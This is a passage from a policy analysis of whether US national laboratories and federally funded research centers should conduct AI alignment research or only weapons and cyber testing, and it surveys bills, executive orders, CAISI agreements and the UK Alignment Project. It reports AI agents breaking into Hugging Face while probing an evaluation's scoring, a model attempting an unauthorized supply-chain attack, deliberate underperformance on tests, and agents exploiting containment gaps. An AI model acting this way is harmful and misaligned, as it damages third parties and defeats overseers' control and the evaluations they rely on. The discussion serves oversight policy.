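The bill requires the program to offer "standardized and classified testing" and, where feasible, classified assessments by independent third parties. Each company would get a formal report on its model. Within 360 days, Congress would get a plan for permanent oversight with a summary of the test results, and the plan would be updated every year. The bill does not require the department to classify the plan, but it has no provision for publishing the results, so outside researchers might learn only what a company or Congress chose to release.

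The program is also mainly for testing. It would have to recommend ways to contain dangerous models, which could require some original research, but the bill does not require anyone to develop better methods of aligning them. The bill does not mention the national laboratories, though they would be an obvious place for the department to do the work. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, while a typical FFRDC lasts much longer.

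The bill has support from people who worry about human extinction. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of that danger, argues that the bill would help the government keep up with a fast-changing field, and finds only a few small faults in it. This is an argument for informing the government, and it would apply equally well if the testers worked outside a research center.

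Congress has done little with the bill. The Senate sent it to the Commerce Committee the day it was introduced, and that was still the latest action in June 2026, according to the legislation tracker LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. That September, after AI agents had broken into outside computer systems, Hawley and Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote and argued that industry-led evaluations were not enough. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported their letter and signs from the Speaker of the House that his chamber would not act on AI before the November election. Two weeks later, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that wider negotiations had stalled. The next day, Hawley was promoting another idea, a law to make companies liable for harm caused by recklessly designed AI agents, according to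 MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*.

If Congress doesn't pass the evaluation bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the bill will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. The new Congress may be more receptive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers and that AI was an important issue for many voters. But the House bill it describes in most detail, the FRONTIER Act, covers incident reports, disclosure and audits.

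Some other proposals explicitly give the laboratories a role. Representatives Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, and Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, introduced the ATOMIC Act in July 2026. It would have the Department of Energy use the laboratories' expertise to test models for nuclear dangers, and would apply to companies that had invested at least $2 billion in AI over five years. According to KDXU's *Maloy Introduces Bill Targeting AI-Related Nuclear Risks*, the tests would also look for deceptive behavior and for unpredictable behavior in high-stakes situations. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an outline from November, would have the laboratories help several agencies write a public scale of AI hazards that includes loss of control. Both proposals would bring alignment questions into the laboratories, but as part of testing.

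### MITRE's federal frontier labs

In May 2025 MITRE, one of the centers' operators, sent the White House recommendations for a national AI research plan (MITRE 2025). They included a set of "Federal Frontier Labs," where AI companies, universities and government would adapt commercial models to federal work and train specialized ones on government data, for open science, defense and intelligence. MITRE thought that packaged computing equipment could be running in the labs within 12 months of approval, with separate systems for open, sensitive and classified research. It also recommended expanding the agreement between Los Alamos and OpenAI. The labs would mostly make AI more useful to the government, much as the Genesis Mission has since set out to do.

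MITRE's recommendations on AI assurance are closer to safety work. Assurance researchers look for repeatable ways to determine what a system must do, rank the ways it could fail, test for those failures and reduce them while the system is in use. MITRE wanted a network of assurance labs for different sectors, linked to the Federal Frontier Labs. One stated aim, that systems "exhibit intended behaviors," resembles alignment, but MITRE's examples are medical devices and self-driving cars, where the question is whether a product does its job safely. An assurance lab could approve a system that passed every hospital trial without testing whether it behaved differently when nobody was checking.

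MITRE comes closest to addressing loss of control when it recommends test environments that would give early warning of advances in AI, including its ability to act autonomously. The stated purpose is to help American industry compete and stay ahead of adversaries. MITRE also says tighter security would benefit research institutions by letting them control what they publish and when. MITRE had an interest in what it proposed, since it runs several FFRDCs and was recommending that the government use them more.

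### Whether a sponsor would pay for it

The case for the centers is weakest in explaining how a list of research topics would become a funded program. The National AI Laboratory's researchers could suggest subjects, but federal agencies would request the work and Commerce would approve it. The Federation of American Scientists acknowledges that contracts from the laboratory's sponsors "will determine its priorities." Suppose one team wants three years to study how models conceal their aims, while Commerce needs to know by next month whether to impose export controls in response to a new Chinese model. Commerce's request comes with a deadline and money. The Federation cites a panel of experts who thought that good sponsors set the objectives and let the laboratory choose the methods. This would protect a team that already had money to study deception, but it would not help if no agency had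 asked for such a study.

The pilot would be particularly vulnerable. The Federation concedes that the pilot could not cover the full range of tasks, but does not say which it would drop. CAISI would judge the laboratory's work, and ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November 2026 that CAISI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its own research. A laboratory under CAISI's supervision might struggle to keep the freedom to publish that the Federation hopes would attract staff.

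The Department of Energy's recent spending supports the same conclusion. Los Alamos and Sandia lead 13 projects in the Genesis Mission, on subjects such as fusion, nuclear fuel and critical minerals (Horwath, 2026, *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump’s Genesis Mission*). The mission shows how quickly the government can fund work after a clear instruction from the president. The White House announced commitments from across the government about eight months after he signed the order creating the mission (*Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission*, 2026). Because the mission's purpose is to use AI for science, this spending does not show that the department turned alignment research down. A president who wanted alignment research from the laboratories could probably get it started just as fast.

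Congress has not given that instruction either. The Hawley and Blumenthal bill would require testing for scheming but, as Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) noted, would provide no new funding, so the department would have to take the money from other work. An earlier bill, the Department of Energy AI Act of 2024, combined AI risk evaluation with $2.4 billion a year for five years. It never became law, and its entry in the AGORA database of AI legislation, *Department of Energy AI Act*, lists it as defunct.

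One remedy would be to reserve part of a center's budget. IAPS recommends guaranteed minimum funding for CAISI within existing appropriations, and Congress or Commerce could do the same for alignment research at an FFRDC. A fifth of a $130 million budget would be $26 million a year, enough for a substantial team, and the center could not spend it on other agencies' requests. The Federation's plan has no such guarantee, so the laboratory's director would have to find a willing agency for each alignment project.

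## The view that the centers should test for security threats only

Security testing attracts sponsors more easily than alignment research. Since 2024 the Department of Energy, the Department of Commerce and the National Security Agency (NSA) have all taken on parts of it, with help from many of the national laboratories. On one view, the centers should limit their safety work to this testing. This view is clearer in how the government has divided the work than in published arguments, because supporters of security testing seldom say that the centers should do nothing else.

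### Why security testing suits the centers

A test of an AI model's weapons risk measures how much the model would help someone trying to build a weapon, so the tester has to know what such people usually lack. Suppose a model correctly explains how to grow a dangerous microbe. A university microbiologist can confirm the explanation, but the danger depends on whether growing the microbe is the step that stops would-be attackers. If past weapons programs managed that step easily and failed at a later one, the explanation adds little danger. Much of the evidence about such failures comes from intelligence work and is classified.

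The law also makes it harder for an AI company to test models on nuclear weapons, because the correct answers are Restricted Data. The company could not get around this by hiring a retired weapon designer, who is still not free to pass on what he knows. Test results can be sensitive too. For example, a public report that a model got the third of five design steps wrong would help anyone who had been relying on its answers.

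A recent case in cybersecurity also shows the value of government knowledge. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* summarizes a joint statement on AI and cryptography that the NSA and two other federal cybersecurity offices issued on December 2, 2026. American AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect the security of some cryptography now in use. The agencies studied these discoveries with the companies and found no immediate and widespread threat. A company can show that its model weakens an encryption method, but it probably does not know which military networks still rely on that method. The NSA is responsible for protecting those networks. A center has this kind of knowledge only when its sponsor shares it.

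Most alignment expertise is outside the national laboratories and federally funded centers. In November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with four outside groups, none of them a federally funded center, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo Research will study whether OpenAI's models could work covertly against their developers' intentions, and whether existing safeguards would catch them. METR will assess alignment and monitoring during the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for success. Goodfire will analyze models while they train, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. The groups can get source code, training data and model versions saved partway through training, and can talk to the engineers. A national laboratory would need similar access and equally knowledgeable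 staff to do comparable work.

OpenAI picked these groups itself, so its choice is imperfect evidence of who is best at alignment research. The Federation of American Scientists objects in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on companies' own evaluations or on outside assessors the companies select. Even so, a laboratory that wanted to hire an experienced alignment researcher today would probably have to recruit from a company or from a group like these four.

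Another argument for the limit is that alignment research, such as interpretability, could take a laboratory's few AI specialists away from weapons tests. No university could take over those tests, while other groups would continue interpretability research without the laboratory. This is a good reason to put weapons testing first, but a weaker reason to forbid alignment research, since the physicist who grades a model's answers on weapon design would not be doing interpretability anyway. The two kinds of work compete mainly for machine learning engineers and secure computers, and a sponsor could pay for more of both.

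### The 2024 instructions and what replaced them

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2024) with the Department of Commerce, agreed that August, divides AI testing between the two departments. Energy, which oversees the national laboratories, leads classified and unclassified tests for nuclear and radiological threats (a radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion). It also tests for chemical and biological threats. Commerce leads unclassified tests for a wider range of dangers, including cyber attacks and the topics closest to alignment, autonomy and loss of control. It also negotiates with AI companies for the models that both departments test.

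The departments also agreed to cooperate on research into AI models and on ways to reduce their risks, which leaves some room for alignment research at the laboratories. The agreement is not legally binding. It runs for five years, to August 2029, but either department can leave on 30 days' notice.

That October, President Biden's national security memorandum on AI gave Energy a more detailed assignment. The White House (2024) told the department, acting mainly through NNSA, to seek within 120 days to develop rapid and systematic tests for nuclear and radiological risks. The work had several parts:

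- computer systems for classified and unclassified tests, including tests that use Restricted Data
- automated tests, with regular updates, and an interface for red teaming, in which experts try to make a model fail or give dangerous help
- technical and legal arrangements for moving models to the test systems quickly and securely, including models that companies keep private
- within 180 days, a first evaluation of a frontier model, finished no more than 30 days after NNSA received it
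- within 270 days, and every year after that, a report to the president on the findings, any corrective action needed and the quality of the test methods

The evaluations had to cover each model as supplied and, where appropriate, versions with extra training or other changes that might make them more capable. The Department of Energy had 270 days to start a pilot project for classified chemical and biological tests, and the NSA had 120 days to develop classified tests of hacking ability.

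The same memorandum directed eight agencies, including the Department of Energy, to "prioritize research on AI safety and trustworthiness" as appropriate. It listed interpretability as a possible subject. This instruction set no deadline and required no report to the president, so an official with a limited budget would have had good reason to do the weapons tests first.

President Trump rescinded the memorandum and its associated guidance in June 2026 through the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The public text of the replacement contains no instruction to test models for nuclear dangers. It gives the Department of Energy other tasks, such as using the Genesis Mission to apply AI to national security and helping companies protect their AI technology. That help may include joint red teaming. The president promised a classified annex within 90 days,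 which could contain a nuclear testing instruction. The department can also continue testing under its agreement with the Department of Commerce. The laboratories have therefore lost a public presidential order with deadlines, but they may still be doing the testing.

One clause in the new memorandum requires agencies to prioritize research on technologies that make AI reliable, robust, "steerable" and controllable. The memorandum defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behavior so that it pursues a given set of objectives, which is close to a definition of alignment. The clause concerns AI that agencies use for their own missions, and it has no deadline. But a weapons laboratory could cite it to justify studying whether Chandler, the model that the three laboratories are training together, follows its instructions.

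### The TRAINS task force and CAISI's agreements

In November 2024 CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, set up an interagency group called the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) task force. Its members jointly develop tests, assess risks and carry out red teaming. The task force covers nuclear and radiological security, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure, conventional military capabilities "and more." Loss of control is not listed, although "and more" could include it.

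The U.S. Department of Energy's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* (2024) lists the taskforce's ten original national laboratories: Argonne, Brookhaven, Idaho, Lawrence Berkeley, Lawrence Livermore, Los Alamos, Oak Ridge, Pacific Northwest, Sandia and Savannah River. All ten are FFRDCs. Pacific Northwest's own announcement that it had joined (PNNL, 2024) also gives the number as ten. The other original members came from the Department of Homeland Security, the National Institutes of Health, and the Department of Defense, including the NSA.

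CAISI chairs the task force. In a May 2026 update to *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reported that participants came from more than 10 agencies. The update did not list the laboratories again, so all ten are confirmed only as initial members. A month later, the president rescinded the memorandum that the task force was carrying out, so the update does not show what instructions the task force works under now.

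The government gets many of the models it tests through voluntary agreements between CAISI and their developers. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first ones in August 2024. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* explains that these agreements gave NIST access to major new models before and after release, but did not provide for public transparency about the tests and left out other frontier companies. On May 5, 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. MeriTalk reported that CAISI had by then renegotiated the two older agreements to match the Trump administration's priorities. The five developers with agreements do not include Meta.

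According to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*, the new agreements let CAISI test models in classified environments, where it will assess their national security risks and abilities. It will also study versions with reduced safeguards or none. A publicly sold model usually refuses to help with weapons, and those refusals show that the safeguards work against that tester but reveal very little about what the model could explain without them. An attacker might get around the safeguards with clever prompts, or steal the weights and train the refusals away. Testing a version without safeguards gives a better estimate of the most help such an attacker could get.

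The same version is less useful for alignment research. Removing a model's refusals changes its behavior, perhaps in unintended ways, so a researcher who wants to know how the public version behaves would have to study the public version too. The agreements allow for alignment research, since NIST's announcement mentions "other research" as well as evaluations before release, but NIST and CAISI have described the national security tests in the most detail.

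### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

The executive order of June 2, 2026, created a separate route for models with advanced hacking skills. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* connects it to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which in April had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. The full text is in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Section 3 gave the agencies 60 days to set up the following process:

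1. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop a classified benchmark, meaning a standard set of tests, for advanced cyber capabilities. They consult NIST and White House officials, and share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate."
2. The agencies determine the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The order leaves the determination to the Director of the NSA, who first consults the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA.
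3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building meets the definition.
4. If the model does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners," under conditions that protect the company's secrets.
5. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

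Under the order, a company can give the government access to a covered model up to 30 days before its trusted partners get it. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware. Participation is voluntary, and the order expressly does not authorize a mandatory license or permit for releasing a model.

The process tests only for hacking ability. Section 3 does not mention nuclear or biological weapons, so a model could give excellent advice on them and still fall below the threshold. It also does not mention alignment tests, so the agencies do not have to check whether a model hides its abilities, evades oversight or attacks computers without being told to. The order does not name the Department of Energy or any of the centers, although the three lead agencies are to coordinate with others "as appropriate."

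The administration finished the framework by its August deadline, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026), but had not published it by mid-October (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). The NSA's deputy director would not say which companies were participating (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

Outside experts gave two main reasons to welcome early testing. In the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of Trump’s new executive order on AI*, Tess deBlanc-Knowles argued that it would let developers know what the government expected and give the government time to protect its own systems and critical infrastructure before a model came out. The second benefit depends on secret knowledge, because defenders must work out which important systems the model could break into. IAPS staff also praised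 the classified benchmarks as part of a more systematic approach to frontier AI security.

De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, calls a security review before release reasonable in principle, because governments have for decades reviewed technologies with both civilian and military uses. She objects to how officials ran the reviews that summer. During the eight weeks when they were preparing the framework, export controls shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a restricted group for the first two weeks. She thinks companies cooperated because resisting would have hurt them more. If so, the testers' access is less voluntary than the order makes it look, which would help the testing but give companies less reason to trust it.

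### Using the centers as outside assessors

The order gives the centers no role, and the Federation of American Scientists wants to change that. In October 2026 it proposed that the Department of Defense designate qualified FFRDCs as third-party assessors. Its stated reason is that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch errors. The Federation names four centers that already have AI and cybersecurity experience and work with the agencies responsible for the benchmark:

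- MITRE's National Security Engineering Center
- the Center for Communications and Computing at the Institute for Defense Analyses
- MIT Lincoln Laboratory
- the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University

The assessor would come between the developer and the agencies, but cleared federal officials would still make the final decision. In FedRAMP, the government's program for approving cloud services, an outside assessor similarly checks a company's security before federal officials decide whether to authorize the service. For AI models, this would limit the centers to checking cyber tests, with no part in studying why a model behaves as it does.

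The Federation thinks the four centers are free of developer money because their agreements with their sponsors restrict outside work. They don't depend on payments from the companies whose models they would assess, so they have no financial stake in whether a model becomes "covered." This is an advantage over an assessor that a developer hires. But the restriction applies to the center, not to everything its operator does. The argument would also be harder to make for the national laboratories, which the Federation doesn't name, because several AI companies have pledged models and computing credits to the Genesis Mission, in which the laboratories take part.

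The Federation concedes that an extra assessor would add time and cost. It calls the cost manageable, given what the centers already have in place, but doesn't estimate how many days the assessor would add. The order sets no time limit on deciding whether a model is covered, so an assessor could do much of its work before the 30 days of access begin. This would still delay a developer that submitted a finished model. If the assessor needed access during the 30 days and took ten of them, the agencies would have 20 left for their own work.

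### The objection from the agent incidents of 2026

The strongest evidence against a security-only limit came from AI agents that did damage without being told to. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 700 agents joined the attack during an evaluation of their hacking skills, METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation was scored. By November, ITPro reported, California was suing OpenAI over what the state's attorney general described as 80 incidents showing a loss of control.

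A test of hacking ability could have shown beforehand that these agents could break into a company's network, but it would not by itself have shown that they would do so when the evaluators wanted them to attack only the targets in the exercise.

Security agencies now treat this as a separate problem. On October 16, 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents. According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that break the limits its operator has set. Unlike an ordinary cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system is the target, a control incident comes from the AI system itself. Examples include operating physical machinery without permission and making unauthorized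 payments.

The definition excludes actions that an attacker caused. If hidden text on a web page told an agent to email a customer's file to a stranger and the agent did so, the agencies would treat the action as instructed. If the agent emailed the file because this was the quickest way to finish its assigned task, it would be a control incident. A security tester can check for the first problem by planting such text, but finding the second requires giving the agent ordinary work without an attacker and watching what it does.

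Supporters of a security-only role can reply that capability tests still indicate the most damage a model could do. An agent that cannot break into a well-defended network with expert help and its safeguards off is unlikely to manage it on its own, whatever its aims. The tests can therefore show which models need strict confinement and which can safely run with less. They also help network defenders, who must fix the same flaw whether a criminal or a runaway agent might exploit it.

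Much of the confinement is also ordinary security work. The October practices recommend giving agents as little access as possible, sending their network traffic through a monitored gateway and being able to shut them down quickly. Developers should also expect agents to often find and exploit mistakes in these barriers. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that the guidance draws on CAISI's experience running secure tests of frontier models. A center could build and attack such barriers without first explaining why an agent tries to get past them, and some centers have long experience with similar problems.

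However, tests can set the limit too low. Testers may not find the best way to bring out a model's abilities, and a model supplied without safeguards may still deliberately underperform. Tests of one agent can also miss what hundreds can do together, as at Hugging Face. The limit also applies only to the danger measured, so a cyber benchmark puts no upper bound on the harm from unauthorized payments.

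The reply also gets weaker as models improve. If a model scores badly on every dangerous task, its aims matter little for safety. A model that scores above the NSA's threshold can do serious damage, so the risk depends on how well its confinement holds and what it does when it finds a gap. Security testers can measure the confinement, but understanding the model's behavior takes alignment research. The centers would need to do some of that research themselves or get the answer from someone who had studied the model.

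## The view that alignment research should stay in open institutions

Nobody has a reliable way to make a highly capable AI system pursue the aims its developers intend, and researchers disagree about which approaches could work. People who want alignment research to stay in universities, nonprofits and other open institutions argue that, given this uncertainty, it helps to have many groups trying different methods and checking each other's results. A center can publish too, but the more its alignment work depends on classified models, the fewer people can check it.

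### The case for open research

Geoffrey Irving left his post as chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, to found Resolution, a nonprofit for alignment research. He brought colleagues from the institute and from Timaeus, a smaller research group. In their launch announcement, the founders explain why they did not join an AI company, where they would have had easy access to models. They think safety research at the companies has narrowed to too few approaches, and that people who arrive with other plans get drawn into more urgent work. They also expect that they may find mainly reasons why alignment is hard, and they think it is easier to speak loudly about that from outside.

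The founders were thinking of companies, but both reasons also apply to the centers. A sponsor's deadline can pull researchers away from long-term work just as a product launch can. A cleared employee who finds an alarming flaw in a classified model can tell the sponsor and, through approved channels, Congress, but not the public.

A weapons laboratory might also study a narrower version of the problem. AI companies disagree about how far a model should defer to people and how far it should act on its own sense of right and wrong. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that runs a podcast on AI risk, Irving placed OpenAI closer to deference and Anthropic closer to letting the model use its own moral judgment. An agency that wants AI for weapons work has reason to prefer deference, and might never pay for research on when a model should refuse an order. This argument rests on incentives,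 and nobody has shown that a laboratory has narrowed its research this way.

Classified work would also exclude many of the people who now want to study alignment, because clearances generally go only to US citizens. When the UK's AI Security Institute offered alignment grants in 2025, it received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The program's website lists Buck Shlegeris, who runs the nonprofit Redwood Research, as a supporter. It also lists Marcelo Mattar, a New York University psychologist who thinks cognitive science can help with alignment, and few people in his field have any reason to get a clearance.

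Some AI companies partly agree. OpenAI gave the UK program $7.5 million in February 2026 and called independent research "essential" because outside teams can try ideas that don't fit any one organization's plans (Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*). But it also said that frontier developers are uniquely placed to do research that needs advanced models and large amounts of computing. That division would leave outsiders mostly with theory and smaller experiments.

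Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, objects to secrecy more generally. In his April 2025 essay for the AI Futures Project, *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, he argues that secretly training AI at least as good as the best people at every cognitive task would raise the risks of losing control of it and of a few people gaining too much power. If only a small group knows that the system exists, few people can spot mistakes in its training, and the public can't object to its owners' plans for it. This is a better argument against secret models than against cleared researchers, because once a model is secret, a team at a center would add some outside scrutiny.

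Most of these people are arguing for more independent research. Their arguments are all compatible with the centers doing some alignment research, but they count against making the centers the main place for it.

### The UK Alignment Project

Britain has funded open alignment research through a government security body. The UK AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million. Its funding had reached £27 million (about $34 million) by February 2026, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, several philanthropies and the Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes also contributed. Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder in the field, spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024 (Transformer's *UK launches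 £15 million AI alignment project*).

The institute shortlisted 101 of the 800 applications and made 60 grants to teams in eight countries, according to DSIT's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Each shortlisted team worked with a researcher from the institute to improve its plan. A separate panel then judged the applications, so that the researchers would not grade proposals they had helped write. OpenAI said its money gave it no influence over the selection.

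Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million. The AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* asks applicants to work on one of two questions: how to prevent AI systems from taking dangerous actions even if they try to, and how to design systems that do not try. The first projects take very different approaches:

- LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning.
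- Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, both economists, are applying the theory of incentives and information to the control of AI systems.
- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose results follow a known probability distribution. Developers could then better predict what kind of model their training will produce.

None of these projects appears to need classified information.

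The Alignment Project's terms are less open than its reputation might suggest. According to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), the funders will decide on any publication limits case by case, and projects with venture capital may face more of them. Recipients own their inventions, but the program gets a worldwide, royalty-free license to use them. The institute pays monthly in arrears, which could be difficult for a small nonprofit, though it may make one advance payment in exceptional cases.

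Grantees can also get computing from Amazon and other providers, including dedicated machines if the work needs them for safety or security. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* also lists API credits, which pay for querying a company's model over the internet. The credits let researchers study how a commercial model behaves, but not look inside it. The listed benefits do not include access to unreleased models or to a company's model weights.

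The same institute tests models for the dangers that concern the national laboratories. Its October 2026 job listings (AI Security Institute) group the cyber and chemical and biological teams under "Risks," and the alignment and red teams under "Solutions." A recent interim director had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. The institute's choice to fund economists and cognitive scientists despite these connections is modest evidence against the worry about weapons customers. But the institute answers to a science ministry, while the weapons laboratories answer to the agency responsible for nuclear warheads.

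Having both kinds of staff also helps when a security test raises an alignment question. During one of the AI Security Institute's tests, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted an unauthorized supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people install). In October 2026 the institute published a study of why the model did this.

The grants have not lasted as well as the testing. In February 2026 the government promised a second round for that summer. According to the program's website, applications are now closed and a similar program in 2026 is unlikely, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants. Irving and several colleagues from the alignment team, which ran the program, had meanwhile left for Resolution. The website gives no reason for the change, so it is unclear whether their departure caused it.

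The institute's overall funding is growing. Its annual budget was about £66 million, according to a column in Mint (*AI oversight*), and in October 2026 the government promised another £120 million (The Straits Times, *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*). *Budget Bytes* (2026), from the industry group techUK, lists the main AI measures in the government's budget, and none is specifically for alignment grants. Open research inside a security body can lose priority even if nobody decides to cut it.

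Private money may fill the gap. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has granted Resolution $160 million, of which $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. The grant is more than four times the Alignment Project's total, and Resolution plans to pass a small part of it on to other researchers. Coefficient Giving is its only funder for now, so Resolution is independent of AI companies and government sponsors but depends heavily on one foundation.

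### When the best models are out of reach

Open institutions can quickly lose access to the most capable models, as the UK institute found in 2026. In April it was the only government organization outside the United States that Anthropic let test Mythos (The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, 2026). In September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to any organization outside the United States, the institute's director told a parliamentary committee (ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). Later that month the Trump administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until US officials had reviewed them (Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*).

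The White House reversed course in October, according to British press reports cited in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026). The institute then began testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, said that a country relying on others' technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (*UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, The Indian Express). A university would have much less bargaining power than the government of a close ally.

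Irving answers that nobody has access to the models that worry him most, because they don't exist yet. Companies experiment on today's frontier models and assume that the results will hold for systems much more capable than people. Researchers can also study such systems with mathematics, or with small experiments designed to expose a problem before it appears in practice. On this view, a classified model is only somewhat closer to those future systems than a public one.

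Irving gives an example of research that needed no AI model. Some developers hope to check the work of very capable AI systems by having two of them debate before a human judge. Beth Barnes, who later founded METR, tested the idea at OpenAI with human debaters arguing about physics problems. The judge did not know the answers and had not seen the background to the problems. One winning strategy was to make a false argument so long and tangled that neither debater could find the error. The honest debater could only say that something seemed wrong, and the dishonest one could demand to know what. Irving says that researchers still have no good solution. Current models can't show how serious the problem will be, because their debates break down after a few exchanges.

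But not every problem will show up in theory or in experiments with people. Irving also recalls a model at Google's DeepMind that had learned to avoid racist statements when answering factual questions. After the team trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems. If a new skill can undo earlier safety training, the many skills that a frontier model has and a weaker one lacks could do the same. Irving told the story to warn companies that trust good behavior to spread, but the warning applies equally to anyone who studies only small models.

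### Whether results from weaker models carry over

Researchers can learn little about one model's safety by measuring another's. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compared how often attackers could get harmful answers from models that anyone can download, and found no general relationship with size. Larger Gemma models were safer, while larger Llama and Qwen models were less safe. In *aiXamine* (2026), safety leveled off at about four billion weights, and the choices developers made late in training mattered more than size. An unreleased model will have had its own late training, so a university cannot predict its behavior from tests of Llama.

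Methods seem to carry over better. In steering, for example, researchers find a pattern in a model's internal numbers that accompanies some behavior, such as refusing dangerous requests, and then add that pattern while the model runs to strengthen the behavior, or subtract it to weaken it. Oozeer and colleagues found such patterns in models of 0.5 billion to 1 billion weights and translated them for use in much larger ones. According to *Position* (2025), a policy paper that reviews the work, a translated pattern cut one hazardous behavior from about 100 percent to under 5 percent, within two percentage points of the result from a pattern taken from the larger model itself. Across seven behaviors, including flattery and hidden triggers planted in training, the translated patterns typically came within 5 to 10 percent of patterns taken from the larger models.

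*Turning the Spell Around* (2025) reports a similar exchange between Qwen models of 14 billion and 32 billion weights. Each became safer with the other's pattern, and the smaller model did better with the larger model's pattern than with its own. The patterns could be swapped directly only because the two models' internal states have the same number of dimensions.

These results are encouraging, but they come from open models and concern behaviors that small models already show, not ones that may appear only in stronger models. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that most studies of size and safety compare only two to five sizes or mix unrelated families of models, and that many stop at 70 billion weights. Companies rarely disclose the size of their frontier models, but the largest probably have far more weights than that. Some trends also reverse as models grow. The evidence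 is a good reason to try open methods on frontier models, but it does not justify assuming that they will work.

*Position* proposes narrowing the gap by requiring companies to release small "analog" versions of their frontier models. Outsiders could then develop methods on similar models without companies having to release their main weights. However, a small model can reveal something about how its developer trained it, so the government might block the releases if it classified training methods.

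### Open methods, cleared reruns

If methods transfer better than measurements, open groups could develop the methods, and people with access to the strongest models could try them there. Irving proposes a version of this in the 80,000 Hours interview. Resolution would identify an obstacle to some training method, using a proof or a small experiment, and show which alternatives overcome it. It would then ask AI companies to scale up the best alternative and repeat the test on their own systems. Irving gives this second step to the companies, but a cleared team at a center could do it if the government classified the models.

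Suppose a university group invents a way to find hidden aims in a model. To test it, the group trains an open model to sabotage a certain kind of computer code, checks whether the method finds the sabotage, and publishes the method, the training recipe and the results. A cleared team then follows the same recipe with a copy of a secret model and runs the method on it. Because the team planted the sabotage, it knows what the method should find, which it would not know if it searched the original model for hidden aims.

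The cleared team would need permission to retrain the model, which the companies have not publicly given to Los Alamos for o3. It would also need people who understand alignment research, because a method can fail on a new model just from being adapted badly. A center that did only security testing would therefore struggle with the reruns. If the method failed, the university group would want to know how, but the cleared team might not be allowed to explain. Outsiders face a similar difficulty with the classifier for nuclear questions that NNSA and Anthropic developed.

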